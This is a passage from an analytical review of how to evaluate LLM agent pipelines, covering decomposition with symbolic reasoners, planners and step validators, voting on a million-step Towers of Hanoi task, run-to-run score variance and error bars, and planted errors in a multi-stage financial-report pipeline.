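Splitting the question without the reasoner lowered F1 by 5.1 points compared with few-shot prompting. Adding the reasoner raised it by 9.7 points, putting the full system 4.6 points ahead. The error rate improved much less, from 21.6% with few-shot prompting to 20.0% with the full system, a difference of one or two items per task. F1 rose more because the full system answered "yes" more often, so it found more of the true cases but also produced more false positives.

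The averages also hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Few-shot F1 | Predicates, model decides | Predicates, reasoner decides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hearsay | 73.2% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| Method application | 81.7% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| Clinical-trial eligibility | 70.8% | 54.6% | 74.5% |

Nearly all the loss from decomposition alone comes from the clinical-trial task. On the hearsay task, splitting the question did slightly better than few-shot prompting even without the reasoner, and seven of the eleven models had a higher F1 when they made the final decision themselves.

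On the clinical-trial task, all eleven models did worse without the reasoner, by 19.9 points on average. The rule for this task depends mainly on one predicate, whether the statement follows from the criteria. That is almost the whole question, so the reasoner mostly passes on an answer the model has already given. Without the reasoner, the model had to decide again, and it often changed that answer for the worse. Sadowski and Chudziak likewise conclude that the extra model call introduces new errors instead of correcting old ones, so much of the gap seems to come from an unnecessary call.

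The reasoner performs the last step of the task without mistakes, but it can't correct a predicate that the model got wrong. Sadowski and Chudziak call its work symbolic verification, but the reasoner isn't a validator in the sense used here because it never rejects a predicate, triggers a retry or returns feedback. Compared with few-shot prompting, the full system lowered the F1 score of the weaker model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, by about six points and raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by about eleven.

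The reasoner's advantage also depends on how the task is split. It falls from 9.7 points to 2.3 with paired predicates, where the model judges each condition and its opposite, such as "in court" and "out of court".

The significance tests treat the 33 combinations of model and task as independent, although all the models answered the same 94 questions in each task. The results are therefore better evidence of how models vary on these three tasks than of what would happen on a fourth. On one further task, diagnosing respiratory infections from symptoms, the full system scored an F1 of 0.145, while few-shot prompting scored 0.979. The same symptoms can fit several diagnoses, so no rule over the predicates gives the right answer, even if a program applies it exactly.

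### Why one cell stays empty

Sadowski and Chudziak couldn't have tested the reasoner without decomposition, because the reasoner takes predicates as input and a one-shot answer is only a "yes" or a "no".

With all four scores, a researcher can divide the total gain into the gain from decomposition alone, the gain from checking alone and the interaction between them. On the classification tasks, the total gain is 4.6 points, and decomposition alone lowers the score by 5.1. Checking alone and the interaction therefore add up to 9.7 points, but they can't be separated without a score for checking alone. More runs of the existing arms wouldn't help, and neither would Shapley values, which also need that score.

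A researcher could add a different check to the one-shot answer, such as a review by a judge, but that would measure a different validator. The experiment supports the narrower claims that the reasoner adds 9.7 points to this decomposition and that decomposition and reasoner together score 4.6 points higher than few-shot prompting.

### Translating first and letting a program solve

The same division of labour, in which the model extracts information and a program computes the answer, can help or hurt depending on which job the model does better. In *Scaling LLM Planning*, Kang (2025) compared two ways of solving 2,296 small workflow problems, in which a system has to call services in the right order to reach a goal. The model either wrote the plan directly or translated the problem into a structured data format (JSON) for a conventional planning program to solve.

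In the August 2025 version, the best model wrote valid plans for 86% of the solvable problems. The best translator produced JSON with every required element and nothing invented for 73% of all the problems, including unsolvable ones. Kang concluded that the intermediate step lowered success, but the best planning result over all the problems was 77%, 4 points higher than the best translation result. Format problems also contributed to the gap, as Llama 3.3 70B, the best planner on that measure, consistently failed to produce valid JSON.

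The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *Scaling LLM Planning* reports the opposite result, that translating problems into JSON before symbolic planning significantly improved success rates. Because the result changes direction between versions of the paper, it can't show that intermediate steps generally hurt performance.

*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) splits the work between a model and a fixed compiler. The model writes a workflow in a form with little punctuation, and the compiler turns it into the JSON that the platform needs. This raised the share of valid files to 99–100%. The remaining errors were missing parts and wrong values, which the compiler translates without correcting.

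### Gates with and without a planner

Afoud and Wu's pilot has all four cells, plus a fifth arm with judges. All five used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model:

| Arm | Runs | Crashed | Correct | No answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No planner, no checks | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Planner | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gates and guards | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Planner, gates and guards | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Planner, gates, guards and judges | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

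The 47 runs cover only five questions. Four arms attempted each question twice. The fifth attempted each question once and had two more runs with its plan judge switched off. The ten crashes occurred when Afoud and Wu removed the limit on the number of steps for the second pass of the two unchecked arms. Each agent then kept calling the same tool until it reached the provider's token limit.

In the raw counts, the planner alone added no correct runs, the checks alone added eight, and both together added one, so the interaction is −7. But the checked arms had guards as well as gates, and the guard against repeated actions could account for all eight added runs by itself. To separate the effects of guards and gates, Afoud and Wu plan to start by running one arm with only guards and another with only gates.

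A question from the pilot shows how a faulty plan can pass checks on individual steps. The task was to name the son of an Italian navigator who sailed for England and explored the east coast of Ignacio Esparza's native continent. The planner's first subtask correctly found Guadalajara in Mexico. The second was to find a navigator connected with that region, and it returned the wrong man. The third was to find who explored the east coast of "the region" in the second result, although that result was a person, and it returned James Cook. Each answer had the right form and appeared in a retrieved text, so it passed the gates. Afoud and Wu propose a gate that compares each result's type with the type the next subtask needs, which would have stopped the run at the third step.

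The judges seemed to undo some of the damage, but they did it by blocking the planner. The plan judge rejected all five plans, mostly because they didn't guarantee that two descriptions referred to the same thing, which no plan can do because it depends on what a search returns. The system fell back to answering without a plan and got four of the five questions right. Across all the checked arms, runs that executed a plan were correct in 1 of 12 attempts, and runs without one in 12 of 15.

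Five questions are too few to establish any of these differences. Even if all five had changed from wrong to right, an exact paired test would give p = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The reported counts are also slightly inconsistent. Afoud and Wu write that the second pass repeated the first exactly in both arms with gates but no judges, yet one of these arms had one correct answer in ten runs, and an exact repeat would give an even number. In informal trials with larger models, the unchecked agents stopped looping, and those with a planner did better than those without, so the planner's effect may reverse with a stronger model.

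### Robots that change the plan during execution

The *DynaHarness* experiments give a much larger sample. A small vision-language model chooses the next skill for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up an object or turning a knob, and ordinary software carries out and monitors the movement. Three arms with the same skills attempted the same 800 episodes, 20 for each of 40 tasks:

| Arm | How it used the plan | Episodes completed |
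|---|---|---:|
| Frozen sequence | Followed a complete sequence chosen at the start | 510 (63.75%) |
| Step-by-step planning | Chose each next skill after the last one succeeded, with fixed retries after failures | 511 (63.88%) |
| Full system | Could also replan after a failure, switch skills, reorder steps or insert a recovery move | 592 (74.00%) |

Looking at the scene again after each successful step made almost no difference. The full system beat step-by-step planning by 10.1 points, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 18.3. It completed 89 episodes that step-by-step planning failed, and the reverse happened in eight. The interval is wide despite the 800 episodes because the gain varied greatly between tasks.

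The paper gives several reasons why this gain can't be attributed to a single component. The frozen arm differs from the full system in how far ahead the model plans and in the format of its output, so the paper treats step-by-step planning as the main control. Compared with that control, the full system still adds several mechanisms at once. In the 783 pairs of episodes with complete logs, it replanned after failures 566 times, switched skills 471 times and inserted 141 recovery moves. These events can overlap, and the counts don't show which ones prevented an episode from failing. Removing the dedicated recovery skills lowered the score by only 0.9 points, which could be chance.

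The comparison shows the value of responding to failures more flexibly, not of detecting them, because the step-by-step arm also detected failures and responded with fixed retries. Some of that value may come from working for longer, since the full system used about 28% more simulated time steps over the logged pairs.

Planning and checking both mattered less than the robot's skills. Removing seven programmed skills for handling objects cut success from 74.0% to 16.6%, about the level of the learned robot policy alone (16.2%). Much of PlanCompiler's lead likewise came from its ready-made functions. The robot software also had information that a real robot would lack, because it read object positions from the simulator and used the benchmark's own success test to end an episode.

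### Checks that the planner writes

In VeriMAP, a system by Xu and colleagues, the planner also writes the tests used to check the results. GPT-4.1 splits the task into subtasks, names the inputs and outputs of each, and writes the tests as either Python code or criteria for a judge. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini carries out the subtasks and acts as the judge. If a result fails, the system retries the subtask with the error as feedback. If the subtask keeps failing, GPT-4.1 writes a new plan.

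Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with single agents, with a planner whose steps nothing checks, and with a planner whose steps a general-purpose judge reviews. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Arm | News questions | HumanEval (code) | BigCodeBench-Hard (code) | School arithmetic | Olympiad problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 61.2 | 81.1 | 27.0 | 90.0 | 25.0 |
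| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Planner, no checks | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Planner and general judge, one pass | 73.2 | 86.5 | 28.4 | 82.0 | 23.6 |
| Planner and general judge | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP, one pass | 75.4 | 91.2 | 31.1 | 89.2 | 32.0 |
| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |

Accuracy on school arithmetic collapsed with a planner and no checks and recovered in the arms with checks, but poor handoffs between subtasks are a likelier cause of the collapse than missing checks. The one-pass arm with a general judge solved 82.0% of the problems, almost 25 points more than the planner without checks. Its checks can't have caused that gain because, according to the paper's appendix, a failed check in the one-pass arms triggers no retry or new plan, and the failed output goes on to the next subtask. The arm without checks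 also lacked the structured inputs and outputs, so its executors had to find what they needed in the raw text of earlier steps.

Comparing each one-pass arm with its full version better measures what acting on the verdicts adds. For VeriMAP, the gain is 9.5 points on BigCodeBench-Hard, 9.2 on the Olympiad problems and 2.7 to 4.4 on the other sets. For the general judge, it ranges from zero to 5.4 points. These gains still include the benefit of extra attempts, because Xu and colleagues had no resampling control. VeriMAP also made more attempts, averaging 1.84 plans per Olympiad problem compared with 1.46 for the pipeline with a general judge.

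The general judge must have accepted every wrong program on BigCodeBench-Hard, which explains its zero there. It accepted a wrong result on 71.6% of the tasks, and the pipeline got the other 28.4% right. The planner's own tests caught many more errors than the judge, letting wrong programs through on 23.0% of the tasks, but they also rejected correct programs much more often, on 21.6% of the tasks.

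VeriMAP's checks could not be tested without decomposition, because they refer to variables and formats that exist only in the plan. The classification study also lacks a condition with checks but no decomposition. Xu and colleagues suggest that having to write tests also improves the plan. VeriMAP's one-pass arm keeps any such benefit but ignores the test verdicts, so it at least separates the effect of writing the checks from the effect of acting on them.

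The pair's advantage also depends on the planner and the task. VeriMAP beat GPT-4.1 alone by 9.8 points on news questions but by only 0.4 on Olympiad problems. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of the news questions correctly, while the same planner without checks answered 74.2% and Claude alone answered 84.4%.

### Voting on each of a million steps

Decomposition and error correction can also work together when neither works alone. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, strong reasoning models almost always failed with more than five or six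 disks.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate model call, with only the information needed for that move. The system sampled answers for each move until one had k more votes than any other. It also discarded responses with warning signs such as a wrong format, because a formatting error may indicate bad reasoning. The system made all the moves without an error, using relatively small models without long reasoning.

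If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At 99% accuracy per vote, the required lead has an enormous effect on the whole task:

| Required lead k | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% |
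| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes about four calls per move, or 4.3 million in all. Decomposition without voting (the k = 1 row) fails. Voting on long stretches of the solution would also fail, because at the same per-move accuracy, a call that writes 500 moves gets them all right only 0.7% of the time. In this task, neither decomposition nor voting helps on its own, and the entire improvement comes from combining them.

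The result doesn't show that a planner or an ordinary validator would do the same. Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance, so no model had to plan them. The votes are fresh attempts at the same step, and agreement between them replaces inspection. Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. In the shop manager's request, suppose the model joins the regions on the correct column only 40% of the time and on the same wrong column the other 60%. Voting until one answer leads by four would then choose the correct column only 16% of the time, and the strong agreement would make the wrong join look more trustworthy.

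## Repeated runs: how far scores move when nothing changes

Many of the arms in the earlier experiments attempted each task only once, and many of the effects are a few percentage points. Rerunning an unchanged system can move its score by that much. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) gives an example from a system that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. One model call sets the ranking, and a verifier then comments on the top diagnosis without changing it, so removing the verifier could not have affected the result. On 624 patients, the share with the correct diagnosis in first place was still lower without the verifier, by 1.28 points in one comparison and 1.76 in another. Removing agents that had no influence on the ranking shifted this score by up to 2.4 points, a difference that would be attributed to those agents in an ordinary ablation.

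### The same system, run again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on 500 real software issues. They tested three models in two agent programs at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation over runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

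Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. At that setting the model always picks the most probable next token, but small rounding differences on the server can change which token that is. In one task, two runs of Qwen3 32B at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens, then worded the next thought slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

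Harikumar saw the same in the PlanCompiler benchmark. On the 50 tasks with SQL round trips, GPT-4.1 passed 42 in its first run and 38 in its second, with identical prompts at temperature zero. On its first run alone, GPT-4.1 would have matched PlanCompiler's score of 42, but it scored 36 under the benchmark's three-run rule.

A score can be much lower when every run must pass than when runs are averaged. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the issues on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

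Current models vary too. *ACED-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents gather causal evidence and act on it, repeated its standard protocol with three of them. These are the fix rates:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39% | 35% | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50% | 35% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 59% | 50% |

A paired test of GPT-6.1 Sol's first two runs gives p = 0.039. If the experimenters had removed a validator between those runs, they could have reported a significant loss. One such result among six reruns isn't surprising, but an experimenter who runs each arm once can't tell it from a real effect.

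Scores can vary more between runs with weaker models. With a weaker model, one fault-diagnosis agent in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three passes, while another scored between 66% and 71%. Either agent could have come out ahead in a comparison based on one pass. With a stronger model, no agent's passes differed by more than 4.5 points.

A judge that scores the results also adds variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reran two agents from scratch three times and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points in their scores. Judging the same transcripts three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points.

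### The winner of a single sweep

In *More Is Not Always Better* (May 2026), Liu tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, a full factorial design like the one in the Lean experiment. The components were planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, each a block of instructions in the prompt. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions that each require several facts. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer. Liu then repeated 16 of the combinations with ten random seeds, the numbers that initialize a run's random choices.

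Tool use alone had the best score in the first sweep, 0.284. Over ten seeds it averaged 0.233 ± 0.039. Other combinations moved as much or more:

| Components | First sweep | Average of ten seeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tool use, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Planning, tool use, reasoning, reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |
| Tool use, memory | 0.180 | 0.227 |
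| Planning, tool use, reasoning | 0.147 | 0.181 |

The top three combinations in the sweep all fell, and the bottom two in this table both rose. The combination of planning, tool use, reasoning and reflection went from third place in the sweep to last among the 11 combinations whose ten-seed averages Liu lists. Tool use with memory went from twelfth place to second.

This pattern follows from selecting the highest score. Each score is a combination's true average plus luck, so the highest of many scores tends to include good luck and overstate that combination's true average. The overstatement grows with more combinations or noisier runs.

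To estimate the size of the bias, suppose that all 16 combinations with tool use had a true score of 0.204, their average in the first sweep, and that luck moved each measured score independently with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of the 16 would then score about 0.275 on average and the worst about 0.133. The actual scores ran from 0.142 to 0.284, so luck alone could have produced almost the whole spread. The ten-seed averages are more informative, and they still range from 0.170 to 0.233.

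Rerunning the winning combination removes most of the bias if the new average excludes the run used to select it. Liu's ten seeds include the first sweep. Without it, tool use alone averages about 0.227 and tool use with memory about 0.232, so the two combinations are effectively tied.

The full agent, with all five components, averaged 0.177 ± 0.049, and tool use alone beat it in eight of the ten seeds (p = 0.023). Leaving out the first sweep raises the p-value to 0.046. This is moderate evidence that the extra components hurt. Liu's table compares tool use with ten larger combinations, and after a standard correction for ten tests, only two of the differences would remain significant, not including the difference from the full agent.

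### Shapley values for planning and reflection

Liu also calculated each component's Shapley value, which is the average change in score from adding that component, taken over every possible order of adding the components. The five values add up to the difference in score between the full agent and the bare model, about 0.163.

Tool use has a value of +0.177, which is larger than that entire difference, partly because its instructions also defined the command for submitting an answer. Planning has a value of −0.029 (95% interval −0.055 to −0.003) and reflection +0.004. On school arithmetic, planning has a value of −0.057 and reflection +0.065.

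A Shapley value needs the scores of all 32 combinations, and Liu repeated only half of them, so these values come from a single sweep. The ten-seed averages allow a partial check, because five pairs of combinations differ only in whether they include reflection:

| Reflection added to | Change in first sweep | Change over ten seeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tool use | −0.072 | −0.040 |
| Tool use, memory | +0.024 | −0.034 |
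| Tool use, reasoning | +0.054 | +0.005 |
| Planning, tool use, reasoning | +0.107 | −0.011 |
| Planning, tool use, memory, reasoning | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Average | +0.023 | −0.017 |

The average effect changes sign, and the largest apparent benefit of reflection disappears. The drop in score from planning is more consistent. Planning lowered the score in all three pairs that allow the same check, by an average of 0.056 in the first sweep and 0.032 over ten seeds.

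Reflection is a weak form of validator. After each observation, the prompt instructs the model to assess whether the information was useful, whether to search differently and whether to submit an answer. No separate component inspects the work, nothing can reject it, and the model receives no new evidence. The result therefore provides little evidence about gates, or about judges that run as a separate call.

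The seeded results also come from one small model on one set of questions. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, adding reflection to tool use raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, but Liu ran that comparison only once. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tool use alone and 0.398 with all five components, again on 100 questions with one seed. Liu takes this as a sign that stronger models tolerate unnecessary components. That may be right, but a test of this size could easily miss a true difference of several points in either direction.

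### Three meanings of ±

A figure such as 0.233 ± 0.039 is ambiguous unless its author explains the ±. A data-processing study shows how much the meaning matters. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, describes a system that plans, writes and runs code to process tables. With the model DeepSeek-3.2, it passed 60, 60 and 64 of 100 database tasks in three runs, an average of 61.3%. At least three numbers could follow that average:

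| Number after the ± | What it describes | Points |
|---|---|---:|
| Standard deviation over runs | How far single runs typically fall from their average | 2.3 |
| Standard error of the mean over runs | How precisely three runs fix the average on these 100 tasks | 1.3 |
| Standard error over tasks | How far the average may be from the average on all tasks of this kind | 4.3 |

The standard error of the mean over K runs is the standard deviation divided by √K. It shrinks as K grows, while the standard deviation settles at a fixed value.

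Liu reports scores of 0.233 ± 0.039 and 0.177 ± 0.049 for the two agents, where the ± values are standard deviations. The standard errors are smaller, about 0.012 and 0.015, and the difference of 0.056 is 2.7 times its standard error. The overlap between the ± ranges is therefore not evidence that the agents perform the same.

Liu does not state whether a new seed also draws new questions, but the size of the variation suggests that it does. With 100 independent answers and an average score of 0.233, the standard deviation of the score can't exceed 0.042. On a fixed set of questions, it could reach 0.039 only if nearly all the questions were equally hard. Liu's ± therefore probably combines variation between runs with variation between questions.

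Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. *ORAgentBench* (2026) appropriately labels its error bars as sample standard deviations over three runs and explains that they are not confidence intervals.

Even a rough standard deviation helps in interpreting a single-run ablation. Khurana's system includes a critique stage, in which a judge reviews the plan before any code runs. On the same 100 tasks, the full system passed 61% with the judge and 68% without it. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, the difference between two runs has one of roughly 3 to 4, so a gap of 7 is suggestive but not conclusive. When the system couldn't revise its code, it also scored lower with the judge, at 59% against 64%. Khurana attributes the lower scores to the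 judge flagging unlikely edge cases and prompting rewrites that introduced errors.

### More runs or more tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty of a score into a part that reruns can reduce and a part that they can't. If a system attempts N tasks K times each, the variance of its average score is

B/N + W/(NK)

B is the between-task variance, which is large when the system nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. W is the within-task variance, the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, where p is the chance of passing a task. It is large when p is near 0.5 for many tasks. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error over tasks.

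The DeepSeek runs provide a worked example. The system passed 49 of the 100 tasks in all three runs, failed 29 in all three and had mixed results on 22. Each mixed task passed once or twice, so its estimated p(1 − p) is 2/9. A standard correction for having only three runs multiplies this by 3/2, which gives 1/3. W is therefore 22/100 × 1/3, or 0.073. For results that are either pass or fail, B and W add up to the average pass rate times the average failure rate, here 0.613 × 0.387 = 0.237. That leaves 0.164 for B. Putting these values into the formula gives:

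| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.1 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.0 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.8 |

Running 300 tasks once each gives a much more precise score than running 100 tasks any number of times. K appears only in the second term, so reruns can't reduce B/N. If none of the 100 tasks contains a join that duplicates rows, rerunning them can't show whether a validator would catch one.

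The same applies to the difference between two arms. If both arms attempt the same tasks, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, but the validator's effect still varies between tasks. It may help on some kinds of task and hurt on others, and only adding more tasks can average out this variation.

Reruns help more when more tasks are borderline. In an example by Miller, where the chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, so unlimited reruns would remove two-thirds of the variance. The reduction may be smaller on real benchmarks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times each. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and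 by 23% at most. These runs used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and reruns would probably remove more variance at higher temperatures.

The right standard error also depends on whether the score is meant to describe these 100 tasks or predict performance on new ones. For these tasks alone, B/N drops out, which leaves 1.6 points for the three DeepSeek runs, close to the 1.3 calculated from the three totals. For new tasks, it is the full 4.3. Treating the 300 results as independent tests gives 2.8, which is too small for new tasks and too large for these 100. Zhou and colleagues found that this mistake made intervals about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

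Two or three runs per task are still worthwhile, because a single run can't separate B from W. New tasks also cost more than new runs, since someone has to write them and check the answers. Zhou and colleagues estimate that, on their benchmark, reruns become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much.

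A total score can stay nearly the same across runs while results on individual tasks change. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of a coding agent had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point index, yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), alongside the score. A value near 1 means the system gets nearly the same result on a given task every time. For the DeepSeek runs, it is 0.69.

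Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce W. At a lower temperature, a question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time can become one it always gets right, and a question at 40% can become one it always gets wrong. The noise then moves from W into B, where reruns can't reduce it. In Miller's example for true-or-false questions, B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of issues at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, so a test at zero would have understated the performance of the system people use.

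### Two tasks without a score

A single missing result can reverse the conclusion of a small study. In *It's Not the Size*, Cho (2026) tested a pipeline with planning, execution, verification and recovery stages on 24 tasks, running each task once. With Gemma 4 E2B, a model small enough for a home computer, the full pipeline succeeded on 20 tasks (0.833). Removing verification and recovery seemed to raise the success rate to 0.909.

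The higher score is out of 22 tasks, not 24, because a run error left two tasks without a score. The apparent gain comes from counting those two tasks only against the full pipeline. Counting them as failures gives 20 out of 24, the same as the full pipeline's result. Excluding them from both arms also gives a tie, at 20 out of 22, because both were web-search tasks that the full pipeline had failed.

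Cho blames the reversal on the search service, which refused requests when it received too many. The full pipeline failed all three web-search tasks, while the pipeline without verification solved one. On the other 21 tasks, the full pipeline solved 20 and the pipeline without verification solved 19. A one-task difference in one run is no better evidence for verification than the original figure was against it. Cho also credits planning and recovery with 24.7% each of the pipeline's gain. Each share represents one task, since the full pipeline solved only four more tasks than the model alone.

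A missing result counts as an error only if the pipeline caused it. If the test equipment failed, the experimenter should rerun the task in every arm. Reporting the number of tasks next to each percentage would let readers spot a changed denominator.

### Retrying selected failures

Khurana also tested a judge that has the system plan again if the final result seems implausible. On eight selected hard tasks, this corrected three of the five wrong results and kept all three correct ones. But choosing tasks because they failed selects for bad luck, so some of the failures would pass on a second attempt without any validator, an effect called regression to the mean.

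Khurana's repeated runs show roughly how much scores vary when nothing changes. With GPT-4o, the system passed 56, 51 and 50 of the 100 database tasks, an average of 52.3%. It passed 38 tasks in all three runs, failed 41 in all three and had mixed results on 21. At least one of these counts must be slightly wrong, because the totals require 43 passes from the mixed tasks, and 21 tasks with at most two passes each can account for only 42. Even so, the counts imply that a task that failed in one run would pass in the next about 15% of the time. For DeepSeek-3.2, the figure is about 19%.

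At those rates, plain reruns would recover about one of five failures, and three or more only 2% to 5% of the time, so luck alone would be unlikely to explain the judge's whole result. But Khurana does not link the eight selected tasks to this benchmark, and borderline tasks are much more likely to pass on a rerun. If each failed task had an even chance of passing, reruns alone would recover three or more of the five half the time. Rerunning the same five failures several times without the judge would show how many of the recoveries were due to the judge.

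The three correct results are even weaker evidence about the harm the judge might do, because a validator that spoiled half of all correct results would still leave all three intact one time in eight.

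## Financial reports with planted errors: checking at each step or at the end

To measure what share of a system's errors a validator catches, experimenters need to know where all the errors are, which they can ensure by planting them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a pipeline that writes financial reports. With a check at each of the three handoffs between stages, 16.2% of the errors survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 60.7% with no check. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their end check could not correct anything, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

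### One false figure through four stages

Each stage is a language model that receives only the text from the previous stage. The Researcher extracts figures from company filings, the Analyst computes changes and ratios, and the Writer turns them into a narrative of 300 to 500 words. The Reviewer checks the narrative for internal consistency, without access to the filings. The 140 questions come from FinanceBench, a set of expert-annotated questions about real filings. After the Researcher finished, a program changed two or three figures per question, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

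Singh and Pawar illustrate the problem with Boeing's cost of goods sold:

1. The Researcher's text gives $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion.
2. The Analyst computes an increase of 8.3% over the previous year.
3. The Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions.
4. The Reviewer finds the reasoning sound and approves the report.

In the example's numbers, the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, so the true change would be a 4% fall, and the report explains a rise that never happened. Finding the error in the raw figure takes a single lookup. Finding the error in the percentage takes two correct figures and a calculation, and the phrase about headwinds contains no number to look up. The example is only an illustration, since its 12.8% error is smaller than the errors the program planted in dollar amounts.

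### Disguised errors and missing ones

In a first experiment, Singh and Pawar applied two detectors to the output of every stage. The judge, GPT-4o, had no sources and could only flag figures that seemed suspicious. The matcher, a gate, compared numbers with reference values. These are the shares of the 346 planted errors that they flagged:

| Text checked | Judge | Matcher | Either |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
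| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection could fall because later stages make an error harder to recognize or because they leave it out. In the main experiment, which had no checks, the share of planted figures still in the text fell from 96.8% after the Researcher to 60.7% after the Reviewer. The denominator for the detection rates is all 346 errors, so an error that the Writer omitted would count as undetected, even though it could no longer mislead a reader. The two experiments used different models, so it is unknown how much omissions lowered the detection rates. But the 23.7% of errors that neither detector flagged in the final text probably include some that were no longer there.

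The stronger judge, Qwen3.5-397B, flagged 87.0% of the errors in the Researcher's text, compared with 51.4% for Llama 3 70B. Singh and Pawar report no false alarm rate for any judge, which matters because a judge that flagged every number would score 100% on this measure.

### Results of the three arms

The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four stages:

| Measure | No check | End check | Check at every handoff |
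|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Rated quality (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The handoff checks clearly worked on these errors. Going by the totals, 163 errors survived only without checks, and nine survived only with them.

The checks caught 76.9% of the planted errors but reduced the share that survived by only 44.5 points, largely because 39.3% of the errors disappeared without any check. The checks also passed the correct value to the next stage, but in 87 of the 266 cases they caught, that value did not appear in the final report. If only a corrected figure counts as a success, the checks lower the failure rate by 27 points, from 73.4% to 46.0%. This standard is strict, since a short report can reasonably leave some figures out.

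Singh and Pawar describe the lower quality score, 3.93 compared with 4.44 for the end check, as a real drawback of checking at every handoff. But the end check could not change the reports, so the arm with that check and the arm without checks were effectively the same system run twice. Their quality scores still differed by 0.28, more than the 0.23 by which the handoff checks lowered quality compared with the arm without checks. The scores also measured internal consistency without access to the sources, so replacing a false figure with a true one would not in itself raise a score.

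### Timing, correction and the answer key

The end check differed from the handoff checks in position, number of checks and what happened after a flag. Its repair rate was zero, so it could not have reduced errors at any position. A test of timing would need an end check that sends its flags and the correct values back to the Writer.

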